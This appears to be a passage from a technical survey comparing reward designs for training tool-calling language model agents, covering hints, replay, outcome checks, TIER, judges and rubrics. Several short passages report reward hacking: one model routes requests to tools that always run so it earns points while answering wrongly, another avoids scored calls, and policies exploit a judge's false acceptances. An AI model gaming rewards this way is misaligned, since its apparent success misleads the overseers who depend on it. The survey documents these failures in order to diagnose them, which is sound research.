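The failure of hints in Hao and colleagues' experiments doesn't mean that a model can't learn from them. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, showed the policy a stronger model's successful tool calls during training and took the reward from the benchmark's own check. A single network serves as both teacher and student. The teacher has the calls in its prompt and the student does not. Training maximises

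$$J = \alpha J_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha) J_{\text{student}}$$

The teacher term rewards successful rollouts but penalises outputs the student would be unlikely to produce. The student term trains the network to produce the teacher's successful rollouts without access to the calls.

On τ-bench's retail tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 23.9% after plain reinforcement learning and between 29.7% and 31.1% with this method, depending on $\alpha$. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips with tools, it scored 27.5% after plain reinforcement learning and 40.7–44.1% with this method. SFT on the stronger model's full reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, scored lower than this method on both benchmarks, with 29.1% on τ-bench and 32.3% on TravelPlanner. Each score is an average over the best stretch of checkpoints from each of three runs, so a late collapse would not show up as it does in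 Hao and colleagues' table.

More detailed guidance was not always better. Penaloza and colleagues tried guiding the model with full tool calls, tool names without arguments, and summaries that the policy wrote itself. The more the added text changed the model's behaviour, the worse the final student tended to be. On τ-bench, training on only the student term worked best when the guidance was tool names alone.

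Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to measure this effect. Their measure, hint reliance, compares how likely the policy is to produce a rollout $\tau$ on task $q$ with the hint $h$ and without it:

$$\rho = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau \mid q, h)}{\pi_\theta(\tau \mid q)}$$

Reliance is near zero if the policy would have been about as likely to produce the rollout without the hint. If $p_h$ is the success rate with the hint and $\rho_c$ is the average reliance of the successful rollouts, the success rate without the hint is at least $p_h e^{-\rho_c}$. With a hinted success rate of 50%, a reliance of 0.5 guarantees at least 30% without the hint, while a reliance of 3 guarantees only about 2.5%. Reliance adds up over the tokens of a rollout, so for long tasks this lower bound can be too close to zero to be useful. Xia and colleagues divide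 reliance by length to compare hints, which gives up the strict guarantee.

Their mathematical example contrasts suggesting that an expression be factored with supplying the factors. For the Paris request, the policy still has to find the missing argument if the hint is "check which unit the tool returns by default", but has nothing left to work out if it is given the full call. *Beacon* (2026), a method for agents that reason about images, restricts hints to subgoals and tool-use strategies and never includes the final answer.

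Designers disagree on whether to keep the hint in the prompt during the update. Beacon removes it, as Hao and colleagues do, so that the model learns to act from the task description alone. But GRPO then treats the rollout as if the policy had produced it without the hint, even if that would almost never have happened. Xia and colleagues keep the hint, which avoids this mismatch but relies on the improvement carrying over to prompts without hints.

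Deleting a hint can also leave mentions of it in the rollout. If the model has written "as the hint suggests", the update trains it to refer to text it won't see in use. Penaloza and colleagues added a penalty for such words, but it made little difference to the final scores. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate hint for coding agents. After failed attempts, the policy reads the test feedback, picks an earlier point to resume from, and writes the next turn in the agent's own voice, including the tool calls. Across three coding benchmarks, a 27-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 13.9 points more than one trained with standard GRPO. Resuming from a saved state also spares the agent from repeating its earlier work, so the gain doesn't come from the guidance alone.

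### Learning from the model's own successes

A model that succeeds occasionally can learn from the same successes more than once, without a reference trajectory. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (Qin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPEAR, a method that stores rollouts with a positive advantage in a buffer and reuses them in later updates. With an outcome check on the Paris request, a rare `forecast` rollout could influence several updates instead of one.

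An old success becomes less informative as the policy improves. SPEAR therefore recalculates its advantage as

$$\tilde A = R - P_{50}$$

where $R$ is the rollout's reward and $P_{50}$ is the median of recent group averages. A success with a reward of 1 has an advantage of 0.75 when the typical group averages 0.25, but only 0.1 when the typical group averages 0.9. Training ignores stored rollouts whose recalculated advantage is no longer positive.

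Replaying successes too early made the policy overfit to the few in the buffer and stop exploring, so SPEAR increases the weight on replay gradually. It also rewards tool calls with a bonus that fades during training. A 32-billion-parameter model stopped writing code after early errors when it had no bonus, and when the bonus was permanent, it made so many calls that it ran out of room for its answer.

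The benefit of replay varied with the model and task. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, replay alone raised the success rate from 56.8% to 74.2%, and adding the bonus raised it to 77.5%. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, most of the same model's gain came from the bonus. Replay alone raised its success rate from 72.8% to 77.3%, and adding the bonus raised it to 88.9%. For the 7B model on ALFWorld, replay alone reached 90.6%, and adding the bonus lowered this to 85.2%.

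Self-imitation can't help with a task the model has never solved. It can also reinforce lucky successes, especially when tools are unreliable. Summarising what went wrong is one way to get past repeated failure without a reference. In *MobileForge* (2026), an agent typed a new file name after text already in the field, and the hint for its next attempt was to clear the field first.

### When to guide, and how to detect dependence

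Guiding attempts with the reference is better than scoring them against it when the designer has a reliable check of the outcome but the policy rarely passes it. If most groups contain both successes and failures, a reference adds little and may narrow the policy. If successes are rare but present, replaying them is a sensible first choice. If there are none, the designer needs SFT, hints or reference rollouts. Without working tools or another way to check the outcome, comparing the policy's calls with the reference may be the only practical reward.

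SFT on failed tasks is risky because a wrong reference may be why every rollout failed. If the reward also uses that reference, correct attempts are rejected and SFT then trains the model to copy the error. An independent outcome check reduces this risk because the designer can run the reference first and discard it if it fails.

To find out whether a model depends on hints, a designer can test it on the same held-out tasks with and without them. Success that keeps rising with hints but stays flat without them is a warning sign. A small gap doesn't rule out a problem, though. In some of Penaloza and colleagues' runs, the teacher learned to ignore the added calls, so teacher and student behaved almost identically and both did worse than a model trained by plain reinforcement learning.

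Methods that train directly on reference trajectories need a different test, because there is no hint to remove. The designer can present the same tasks in a second call format, which would have exposed the drop to 0% after SFT in Hao and colleagues' study. The designer can also track the share of successful rollouts that follow the reference's sequence of calls. If that share approaches 100% on tasks with several known solutions, the model is probably copying the reference's route even though the reward accepts others.

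## Rewarding outcomes and successful execution instead of matching calls

The simplest way to stop penalising correct alternatives is to ignore the calls and reward the outcome. But a model that rarely succeeds then gets little signal to learn from, so several groups have added rewards for individual turns, for parts of the final state, or for calls that run without error.

### A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise

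Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for a plain outcome reward in *MUA-RL*. They trained customer-service agents on 165 τ-bench tasks (115 retail and 50 airline), with GPT-4o playing the customer. The agent earned 1 if it completed the task and 0 otherwise. They say rewards for format, tool names and successful calls can discourage trial and error. A plain reward lets the agent complete the task in any way and gives no credit for well-formed but useless calls. Like Tan and colleagues, they dropped τ-bench's check that the agent mentions certain information, because it interfered with learning to use the tools.

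Each model first had a short round of SFT on about 2,000 synthetic conversations. The table gives success rates in per cent on τ²-Bench (the revised version of τ-bench) and BFCL's multi-turn tasks.

| Model | Stage | Retail | Airline | Telecom | BFCL multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 41.0 | 12.5 | 19.1 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | After SFT | 31.4 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | After reinforcement learning | 49.8 | 19.0 | 21.8 | 14.6 |
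| Qwen3-32B | Untrained | 50.2 | 23.5 | 24.8 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | After SFT | 58.2 | 31.1 | 19.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | After reinforcement learning | 67.3 | 45.4 | 28.3 | 28.4 |

The largest gains are in retail and airline, the two domains in the training data. Telecom is a better test of transfer because it was not in that data. SFT lowered both models' telecom scores, and reinforcement learning then raised them to slightly above their starting level. On BFCL, most of the improvement came from SFT. When Zhao and colleagues skipped SFT, the 32B model still reached 61.6% on retail and 41.0% on airline, but its BFCL score (19.3%) was no better than before training.

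These experiments show that a plain reward can work on long conversations. Every run used the same reward, so there is no evidence here that it works better than a more detailed one.

### Final-state checks in a laboratory's training pipeline

A team at Amazon made a similar choice when training an open model with 106 billion parameters (*Rufus-Air*; Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The general tool-use stage of training runs in about 1,000 simulated environments, each with its own database and around 35 tools. One task in a music-streaming environment is to create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. When the agent finishes, a program written for that task checks the database and returns 1 or 0.

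The team removed two other rewards that came with the environments. The first rewarded the agent for following a procedure to discover tools before calling them. The team made this procedure unnecessary by putting every tool's specification in the prompt. The second came from a language-model judge that compensated for faults in the environments. Instead of using the judge, the team discarded tasks that neither a stronger model nor the starting policy ever solved. They then removed tasks that the policy always or never solved, which left about 2,000 of the original 10,000.

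Success on τ²-Bench's retail tasks rose from 74.0% to 83.8% during this stage, and on MCP-Atlas, another tool-use benchmark, from 35.0% to 42.8%. Scores for mathematics, coding and instruction following held steady or rose slightly. As with MUA-RL, no comparison run used a different reward.

An outcome check can also fail a rollout for reasons unrelated to the agent. In the later coding stage, some simulated computers did not start and some connections dropped. Scoring those rollouts 0 would have created false negatives and lowered the group average, so Chang and colleagues removed them from their groups before computing advantages.

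### How often a sparse reward gives no signal

If a model solves a task in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time ($0.99^8$). A group of 64 contains none 53% of the time, and a 90% chance of at least one success requires about 230 attempts. Success rates this low are common on long tasks. For example, a model that gets each step right half the time completes 1.6% of six-step tasks.

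Easy tasks waste attempts too. When Chang and colleagues prepared questions for a search agent, they sampled eight attempts at each one. The model never solved 15.5% of the questions and always solved 31.4%, so almost half would have provided no training signal for GRPO.

Filtering out such tasks saves computation but doesn't teach the model to solve the hard ones. Some hard tasks become solvable anyway as the policy improves on others. In MUA-RL's training runs, the share of tasks on which all eight rollouts failed declined steadily. A designer can't count on this improvement if the policy fails nearly every task at the start.

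### Rewarding each turn

In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) tried to provide more signal by scoring every turn of an airline conversation. Their first version gave 1 point for a call that exactly matched a reference call, at least 0.5 for a partial match, 0.3 for a lookup, 0.1 for any other change to the database, and −0.1 for an error. They normalised each turn's points against the same turn in the other rollouts and added the result to the outcome advantage.

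Training with per-turn rewards made both models worse. A 30-billion-parameter model fell from 58% to 54% on τ²-Bench's airline tasks, while the same algorithm with only an outcome reward raised it to 68%. A 4-billion-parameter model fell from 63.8% to 57.3%, compared with 64.6% for the outcome reward.

The points for lookups were part of the problem. Lookups were equally common in successful and failed rollouts, so rewarding them gave almost no information about what led to success. The per-turn advantage of a lookup averaged only +0.05. Adding the outcome advantage brought the average to −0.65, so the update discouraged the lookups that the designers had meant to encourage.

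To fix the problem, Modecrua and colleagues used 5,952 earlier rollouts to measure how well each kind of turn predicted success, then reset the points accordingly. Exact matches still earned 1 point, lookups got 0, and unmatched changes to the database got −0.1. They also changed the advantage formula so that distant rewards count for less and the separate outcome term has a weight of 0.3. With both changes, the larger model reached 69.5% and the smaller one 66.7%.

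The gain over the outcome reward is small. The larger model succeeded in three more of the 200 test conversations, although the share of tasks it solved in all four attempts rose more, from 44% to 53%. The test tasks may also partly overlap with the training tasks. Modecrua and colleagues trained on τ-bench and tested on τ²-Bench, whose tasks they describe as separate, but τ²-Bench kept a revised version of τ-bench's airline domain.

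The 14-point gap also isn't a clean measure of the harm from per-turn rewards, because the outcome-only run used a learning rate three times as high. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the gap to that difference, 25% to updates spent on uninformative turns, and only 5% to advantages that pointed in the wrong direction. Another of their runs, which used ordinary GRPO and an outcome reward, also ended at 54%. The study provides good evidence against giving points for routine calls, but only weak evidence against per-turn rewards in general.

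The repaired reward still compares calls with a reference, so a valid alternative can lose points. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, avoid this by using 10,000 rollouts labelled by DeepSeek-R1 to train a small model to predict whether each call was necessary and well made. Adding this model's scores to an outcome reward raised a 7B search agent's average on seven question sets from 46.9% to 48.6%. In an early version, the agent learned to avoid low scores by calling tools less often. Normalising the scores separately for each turn fixed this.

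### Partial credit for the final state

A reward can also give credit for a partly correct result without looking at the calls at all. Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, compare the changes an agent made to a database with the changes the task required:

$$R_{\text{goal}} = \frac{|\mathcal{P}_{\text{match}}|}{|\mathcal{P}_{\text{required}}| + U}$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_{\text{required}}$ is the set of required changes, $\mathcal{P}_{\text{match}}$ is the subset the agent made correctly, and $U$ is a penalty for unrequested changes. Each unrequested change adds at least 1 to $U$, and creating or deleting a whole record adds more. A format check makes up the remaining tenth of the training reward.

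Suppose a user asks the agent to update Alice's address. If the agent updates Bob's instead, it gets 0, even though every call ran successfully. If it updates both, it gets 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. On a task with four required changes, an agent that makes three of them and no other changes gets 0.75, whereas an all-or-nothing check would give 0. Partial credit matters for StateForge's tasks, which average 69 tool calls.

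After SFT on the same environments, training with this reward raised a 4B model from 85.3% to 91.2% on τ²-Bench and a 9B model from 90.6% to 91.7%. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, neither model gained more than a quarter of a point. The main experiments compare each model before and after this training, so they don't show whether graded credit was better than a pass-or-fail reward.

Partial credit can also reward an agent for leaving the user worse off than if it had done nothing. If a user asks to cancel one flight and book another, an agent that only cancels may earn half the points, even though the user would be better off with an agent that did nothing and earned none. The target end state comes from one reference execution, so the reward still rejects other acceptable end states. Fei and colleagues list support for several acceptable outcomes as future work.

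### TIER: credit for calls that fit the tools and run

State-based rewards can't help with read-only tasks such as the Paris request. TIER gives intermediate credit on such tasks by checking calls against the tools. Kulkarni and colleagues call a reward trajectory-invariant if it depends only on properties a program can verify from the rollout and the tool environment, not on similarity to a reference trajectory.

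For example, an agent looking for highly rated Japanese restaurants can filter by cuisine first or by rating first and earn the same reward.

TIER adds up four terms and scales the total to between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{spec}} + R_{\text{exec}} + R_{\text{answer}}}{10}$$

| Term | Maximum | How a rollout earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 | The program can parse the output; if not, the whole reward is 0 |
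| Specification | 3 | One point each for existing tools, correct argument names and correct argument types |
| Execution | 1 | Every call runs without error |
| Answer | 5 | The final output matches the reference answer |

Each mismatch in argument names or types reduces the relevant point by 0.25. If the rollout names a tool that doesn't exist, the whole specification term is 0, because there is no specification to check the call against. The execution term is all or nothing because a failed step usually spoils the steps that depend on it.

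The four Paris rollouts score as follows. B loses nothing on the specification term because `unit` is optional.

| Rollout | Format | Specification | Execution | Answer | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the reference call | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1.0 | +1 |
| B: `unit` missing, answer in °F | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| C: correct answer from another tool | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1.0 | +1 |
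| D: irrelevant news search | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

C now gets the same credit as A. The advantages are the same as those from a plain outcome check, because all four rollouts earn 5 points for valid calls.

The extra terms matter when no rollout in a group is correct. The next group contains rollout B and three worse attempts. The tool is assumed to reject any argument it doesn't recognise.

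| Rollout | Format | Specification | Execution | Answer | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: broken JSON | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.21 |
| F: invented tool `temperature_now` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.71 |
| G: `get_weather(city="Paris", units="C")` | 1 | 2.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | +0.65 |
| B: `unit` missing, answer in °F | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +1.27 |

An outcome reward gives all four rollouts an advantage of zero. TIER moves the policy away from broken and invented calls and towards calls that run. But it doesn't give a valid call more reward for being closer to the answer. If D, the news search, replaced B, D would also get +1.27.

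GRPO makes this worse by turning small differences in reward into full-sized advantages. Chang and colleagues had a related problem with a graded reward for their search agent. Dividing by the standard deviation gave a single success in a group the same advantage whether its reward was 1.0 or 0.1 above the others. They removed this step, and success on held-out questions was higher at every point where they compared the two versions. The same change would reduce B's advantage in the group above from 1.27 to 0.26.

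The large weight on the answer is another safeguard. When Kulkarni and colleagues used lower weights, the model learned to write valid calls without getting the answer right, and training stalled. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, one is correct, three make valid calls but give a wrong answer, and four invent a tool. With 5 points for the answer, their advantages are +2.10, +0.45 and −0.86 respectively. With only 1 point, they would be +1.34, +0.87 and −0.99, so a wrong answer from a valid call would be reinforced almost two-thirds as strongly as a correct one.

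### Results on DepthBench

Kulkarni and colleagues built DepthBench to test how rewards perform as tasks get longer. It has 163 handwritten tools that always return the same output for the same input, and 1,710 requests that need between zero and six calls, where zero means that no available tool can answer the request. The test tasks use none of the tools from training.

They trained Qwen3-8B with each reward under the same settings. The outcome-only reward checks the format and the final answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent by number of steps. It also includes two versions of TIER that each lack one term, and two results for the untrained model.

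| Training or prompt | Overall | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIER | 98.57 | 99.38 | 97.89 | 93.33 | 90.00 |
| ToolRL's reward | 67.49 | 90.00 | 14.74 | 24.44 | 0 |
| Outcome only | 66.15 | 94.38 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| TIER without the execution term | 71.28 | 95.21 | 14.74 | 22.22 | 0 |
| TIER without the specification term | 63.58 | 87.29 | 12.63 | 2.22 | 0 |
| Untrained | 35.51 | 48.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
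| Untrained, three examples in the prompt | 79.56 | 85.25 | 72.12 | 69.57 | 50.25 |

The overall scores understate the difference because, judging from the averages, about 70% of the test tasks need at most one call. On tasks that need two or more calls, only the model trained with the full reward was reliable.

Without the specification term, the model hacked the reward by sending most requests to a few tools that always run, which earned it the execution points while it gave wrong answers. Kulkarni and colleagues found this by reading rollouts every 100 steps. The specification and execution terms both check whether a call is valid, but they catch different errors, and neither alone was enough for tasks with five or six steps.

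The choice of algorithm made less difference. With TIER's reward, standard GRPO reached 97.17% overall and DAPO reached 93.21%, although the model trained with DAPO solved only 70% of the six-step tasks.

The advantage shrinks on other tools. The next table shows BFCL version 3 scores after training on 1,240 DepthBench examples.

| Training | Overall | Synthetic single-turn | Multi-turn | No suitable tool |
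|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.31 | 88.81 | 33.38 | 79.08 |
| TIER | 68.92 | 85.94 | 39.12 | 87.65 |
| Outcome only | 66.30 | 85.00 | 34.00 | 83.56 |
| SFT | 61.47 | 84.12 | 19.25 | 90.33 |
| ToolRL's reward | 37.27 | 84.10 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

TIER beat the outcome reward by 2.6 points here, compared with 32 points on DepthBench. It scored 4.6 points higher than the untrained model overall, but slightly lower on synthetic single-turn calls.

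### Does trajectory invariance explain the gap?

Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the poor results with ToolRL's reward to its penalty for valid alternatives. That penalty should do more harm on longer tasks, but accuracy with the reward was higher on four-step tasks (24.44%) than on two-step tasks (14.74%). Two-step tasks should leave little room for alternatives, because the second call often needs the result of the first. Kulkarni and colleagues also point to the unstable reward during training, but a count of the correct rollouts that ToolRL's reward rejected would be more direct evidence.

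ToolRL's reward has also produced much higher BFCL scores elsewhere, with 53% for Qian and colleagues' 3B model and 58% for Liu, Yin and colleagues' 7B model. The 37.27% here comes from a larger model that scored 64.31% before training. The breakdown is also odd, because the trained model correctly made no call on 92.16% of DepthBench's requests that had no suitable tool, but on only 0.81% of BFCL's.

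Such a large difference between two tests of the same ability suggests a problem with the prompt or output format. Hao and colleagues' collapsed model had a similar problem, failing in one call format but not in another. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a study in which minor changes to the test software reversed rankings on tool-calling leaderboards. The BFCL score for ToolRL's reward is therefore a poor guide to how well that reward works in general.

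TIER's advantage on NestFUL, a benchmark of nested calls, is harder to attribute to the BFCL set-up. A model has to reproduce NestFUL's stored calls exactly. The model trained with TIER did so on 68.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for the model trained with ToolRL's reward, even though that reward trains models to match reference calls.

The outcome reward probably failed more because of the starting model. Untrained Qwen3-8B solved no two-step tasks, but it solved 72% of them after seeing three examples in its prompt. It could evidently plan two calls, but it probably didn't know the notation DepthBench uses to pass one call's result to the next. With a success rate near zero, an outcome reward had almost nothing to reinforce, whereas the model could first learn the notation from TIER's validity terms.

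This would also explain why the plain reward worked for Zhao and colleagues and for Chang and colleagues, whose models had been through SFT before reinforcement learning. A fairer test of TIER would train with each reward from a model that can already produce the format. TIER might still have an advantage, but probably a smaller one than 90% against 0%.

Some of the failed runs may also have needed more training. With TIER's full reward, standard GRPO stalled at a reward of about 0.72 to 0.75 between steps 100 and 350, then improved sharply after step 400. A model can therefore start improving again after a long plateau, but all the runs lasted 1,000 steps, so the failed ones had already continued well past the point where this one improved.

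The evidence comes from one group, which designed both the reward and the main benchmark and tested only one model size. No independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. The nearest comparison at a large laboratory is the work of the Amazon team, who removed a format reward instead of adding one.

TIER doesn't require a particular sequence of calls, but it still needs a reference answer, so an outdated or mistaken answer does as much damage as it would under any other outcome reward. TIER can also miss side effects. If an agent reports the right temperature in Paris but also cancels the user's hotel booking, it still receives a reward of 1.0, because every call runs and the answer is correct. A check like StateForge's would penalise the cancellation.

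### When the tools can't run freely

TIER assumes that running a call during training is cheap, repeatable and safe. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that real tools can be slow, charge for each use, limit the number of requests or have irreversible effects.

Their own reward still depends on the reference call when there are no working tools. To train on ToolACE and xLAM-60k, which supply only specifications and stored calls, they built stand-in tools that repeat the arguments back. With no real output to compare, they counted an answer as correct if the required arguments matched the stored call, and they ignored optional ones. On the Paris request, this rule would accept B, because `unit` is optional, and reject C.

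The models trained this way scored 64.66% on BFCL with ToolACE and 63.02% with xLAM-60k, close to the untrained model's 64.31%. Some of the shortfall came from the data. In xLAM-60k, the stored calls often did not match the tools' specifications, so the reward could penalise a call for following the specification.

Another option is to record tool replies in advance and reuse them. *CacheRL* (2026) did this for a 4B model, but in half the rollouts the stored reply did not exactly fit the call. Reinforcement learning never changed the validation reward by more than 0.01 from its level after supervised fine-tuning. More data, more trainable parameters and a reward without random noise made no difference, and the paper concludes that the quality of the stored replies limited improvement. Performance fell by 17.2% when the reward did not allow for inexact replies, because the model was then penalised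 for replies it had not caused.

*Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trains agents for Atlassian's workplace software without a live connection to it. Its verifier instead checks argument values and the order of the calls, which takes less than a second. This is practical for a narrow set of tools with few valid routes, but it brings back the false negatives of call matching.

### How much to add to an outcome check

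If the tools run, the sampling test for choosing between exact match and partial credit also works here, with an outcome check replacing the reference call. A plain reward is enough if many groups contain both successes and failures. If most groups contain only failures, the failed rollouts show what to add to the reward.

Calls that don't parse or that name missing tools indicate a formatting problem. A short round of SFT may fix it with less work than a new reward, and TIER's specification and execution terms can fix it during training. If the calls already run but the answers are wrong, those terms won't help, because every rollout scores 0.5 and so the advantages are zero. Training then needs credit for a partly correct final state, easier tasks, or guidance from a reference trajectory.

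## Rewards from judges, rubrics and the probability of the reference answer

An outcome reward requires a way to decide whether the final answer is right. For the Paris request, a program can look for the text "18 °C", but it would reject "18 degrees Celsius", which is just as good an answer. The usual remedy is a judge, a second language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, then decides whether the policy's answer is correct.

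### How accurate judges are

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well judges and rules recognise correct answers. It pairs each of 1,000 reasoning questions with one correct and one incorrect response, and at least two people labelled every response. The table gives accuracy in per cent for math-verify, a widely used matching program, and for four language models acting as judges.

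| Verifier | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | Average | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 85.6 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8 | 63.6 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 61.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.2 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 79.6 | 81.1 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8 | 89.8 | 95.8 | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0 | 94.8 | 99.2 | 91.4 | 95.9 | 87.9 |

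Half the responses in the main set are correct, so guessing would score 50%, and math-verify scores only 51.6% on text answers. A strict rule like this rarely accepts a wrong answer. If math-verify accepted none, its score would mean that it recognised only 3.2% of the correct text answers and that the rest were false negatives.

The hard set contains 1,000 responses on which five strong judges split three to two. Of these, 709 are wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9%, and GPT-4o-mini scores only 72.3%. These cases are unusually contentious, but training can make such cases more common because the policy earns reward for any answer the judge wrongly accepts.

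The judges rely heavily on the reference answer. Without it, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the main set fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and most other models lost between 5 and 19 points. Even with the reference, judges often rejected answers that listed the right values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified. Sorting lists and simplifying expressions before judging can remove some of these errors.

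Judges have already replaced text matching in some agent training. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (Agents-A1 team, 2026) describes a search agent with 35 billion parameters that was trained with a judge. The judge accepts paraphrases, other number formats, and answers that contain the correct information as a clear phrase, but rejects contradictory or evasive answers. A judge also needs to see the question. For example, if the user asked for a temperature in Celsius and the reference is "18 °C", an answer of "64 °F" is correct to the nearest degree but in the wrong unit.

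A strict rule's mistakes are mostly rejections of correct answers, so a designer can accept whatever the rule accepts and send only its rejections to a judge. This saves computation, which matters because a judge that reasons before deciding can use as much as the policy does to generate its attempts.

### How much judge error training tolerates

Suppose a judge accepts correct answers with probability $a$ and wrong answers with probability $b$, and its errors are otherwise random. The expected rewards then differ by

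$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{wrong}] = a - b$$

As long as $a$ is larger than $b$, random errors weaken the training signal but don't reverse it. If a judge rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of incorrect ones, $a - b$ is still 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on coding tasks in which random errors at rates of up to 20% changed the validation reward by only about a point.

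False acceptances do the most damage when the policy is weak. If the policy is right 5% of the time, a judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones accepts twice as many wrong answers as correct ones. A real judge's errors are also systematic, so they can reinforce the same kind of wrong answer every time, as wrong references do.

Plesner and colleagues therefore tested real judges instead of simulated errors. The judges checked each response against a list of criteria, such as whether a medical answer advised seeing a doctor, rather than against a reference answer. Twelve judges each provided the rewards for separate GRPO runs. Three stronger models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then scored the trained policies.

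The table shows six of the judges and the scores on hard tasks from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. F1 measures how well a judge agrees with the three stronger models. It combines the fraction of the judge's acceptances that the stronger models also made with the fraction of the stronger models' acceptances that the judge also made.

| Judge used in training | F1 | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
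|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Agreement identifies very poor judges but doesn't rank the rest reliably. Training with LFM2 24B, the judge with the lowest agreement, left the two smaller policies worse than before, and the 1.7B policy's responses shrank from 808 tokens to about one. But Gemma 4 26B trained better policies than GPT oss 20B at all three policy sizes, despite its slightly lower agreement.

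Qwen3 8B is the most worrying case, because its agreement was as high as Gemma 4 26B's, yet every policy trained with it collapsed. Self-judging can't be the whole explanation, since the 4B and 1.7B policies also failed. Plesner and colleagues do not identify the cause. In their initial screening, Qwen3 8B gave no verdict on 8.2% of criteria even after three attempts, which may have contributed to the collapse.

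Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B as the judge and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because Opus charges more per token. Across medical, legal and financial tasks, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored on average 0.01 below the best policy in each comparison. However, Plesner and colleagues picked this judge after seeing the training results. They never trained a policy with any of the three strongest judges, so a better judge might have produced a better policy. They also didn't repeat runs under controlled conditions, so small gaps may be due to chance.

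In VerifyBench, Yan, Jiang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with five different verifiers, and the more accurate ones generally produced larger gains. Accuracy may have mattered more than in Plesner and colleagues' study because the reward was a single verdict on the final answer. Tasks in Plesner and colleagues' study averaged between 11 and 18 criteria, depending on the dataset. With 11 equally weighted criteria, one wrong verdict changes the reward by 0.09, whereas a wrong verdict on a single answer such as "18 °C" changes it by 1. The tolerance for wrong verdicts they found may therefore not extend to judges that make one decision per rollout, as many judges for tool use do.

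### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge checks separately. It suits tasks with no single right answer, such as advising a user on what to pack for Paris. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong model read a reference answer for each task and write 7 to 20 criteria. In one version of their method, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

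$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion $j$, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding common mistakes. In the other version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This version usually worked better, although it is harder to see how the judge arrived at the rating.

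Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several rewards and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench tasks. The rubric rewards in this table use the single rating.

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's rating, no reference | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written without the reference | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |
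| Rubric written from the reference | 35.9 |

A rubric derived from the reference answer scored 4.2 points higher than direct comparison with the reference. A rubric written without the reference scored only 0.3 points higher than direct comparison, which is too little to establish an advantage, although Gunjal and colleagues call it significant. The reference therefore still matters a great deal, even when the judge never sees it during training.

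HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, which may favour models trained on rubrics. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and scored the trained models, so some of the gain could come from learning what that judge accepts. On GPQA-Diamond, a more independent test made up of multiple-choice science questions, the rubric reward beat a plain rating without a reference by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

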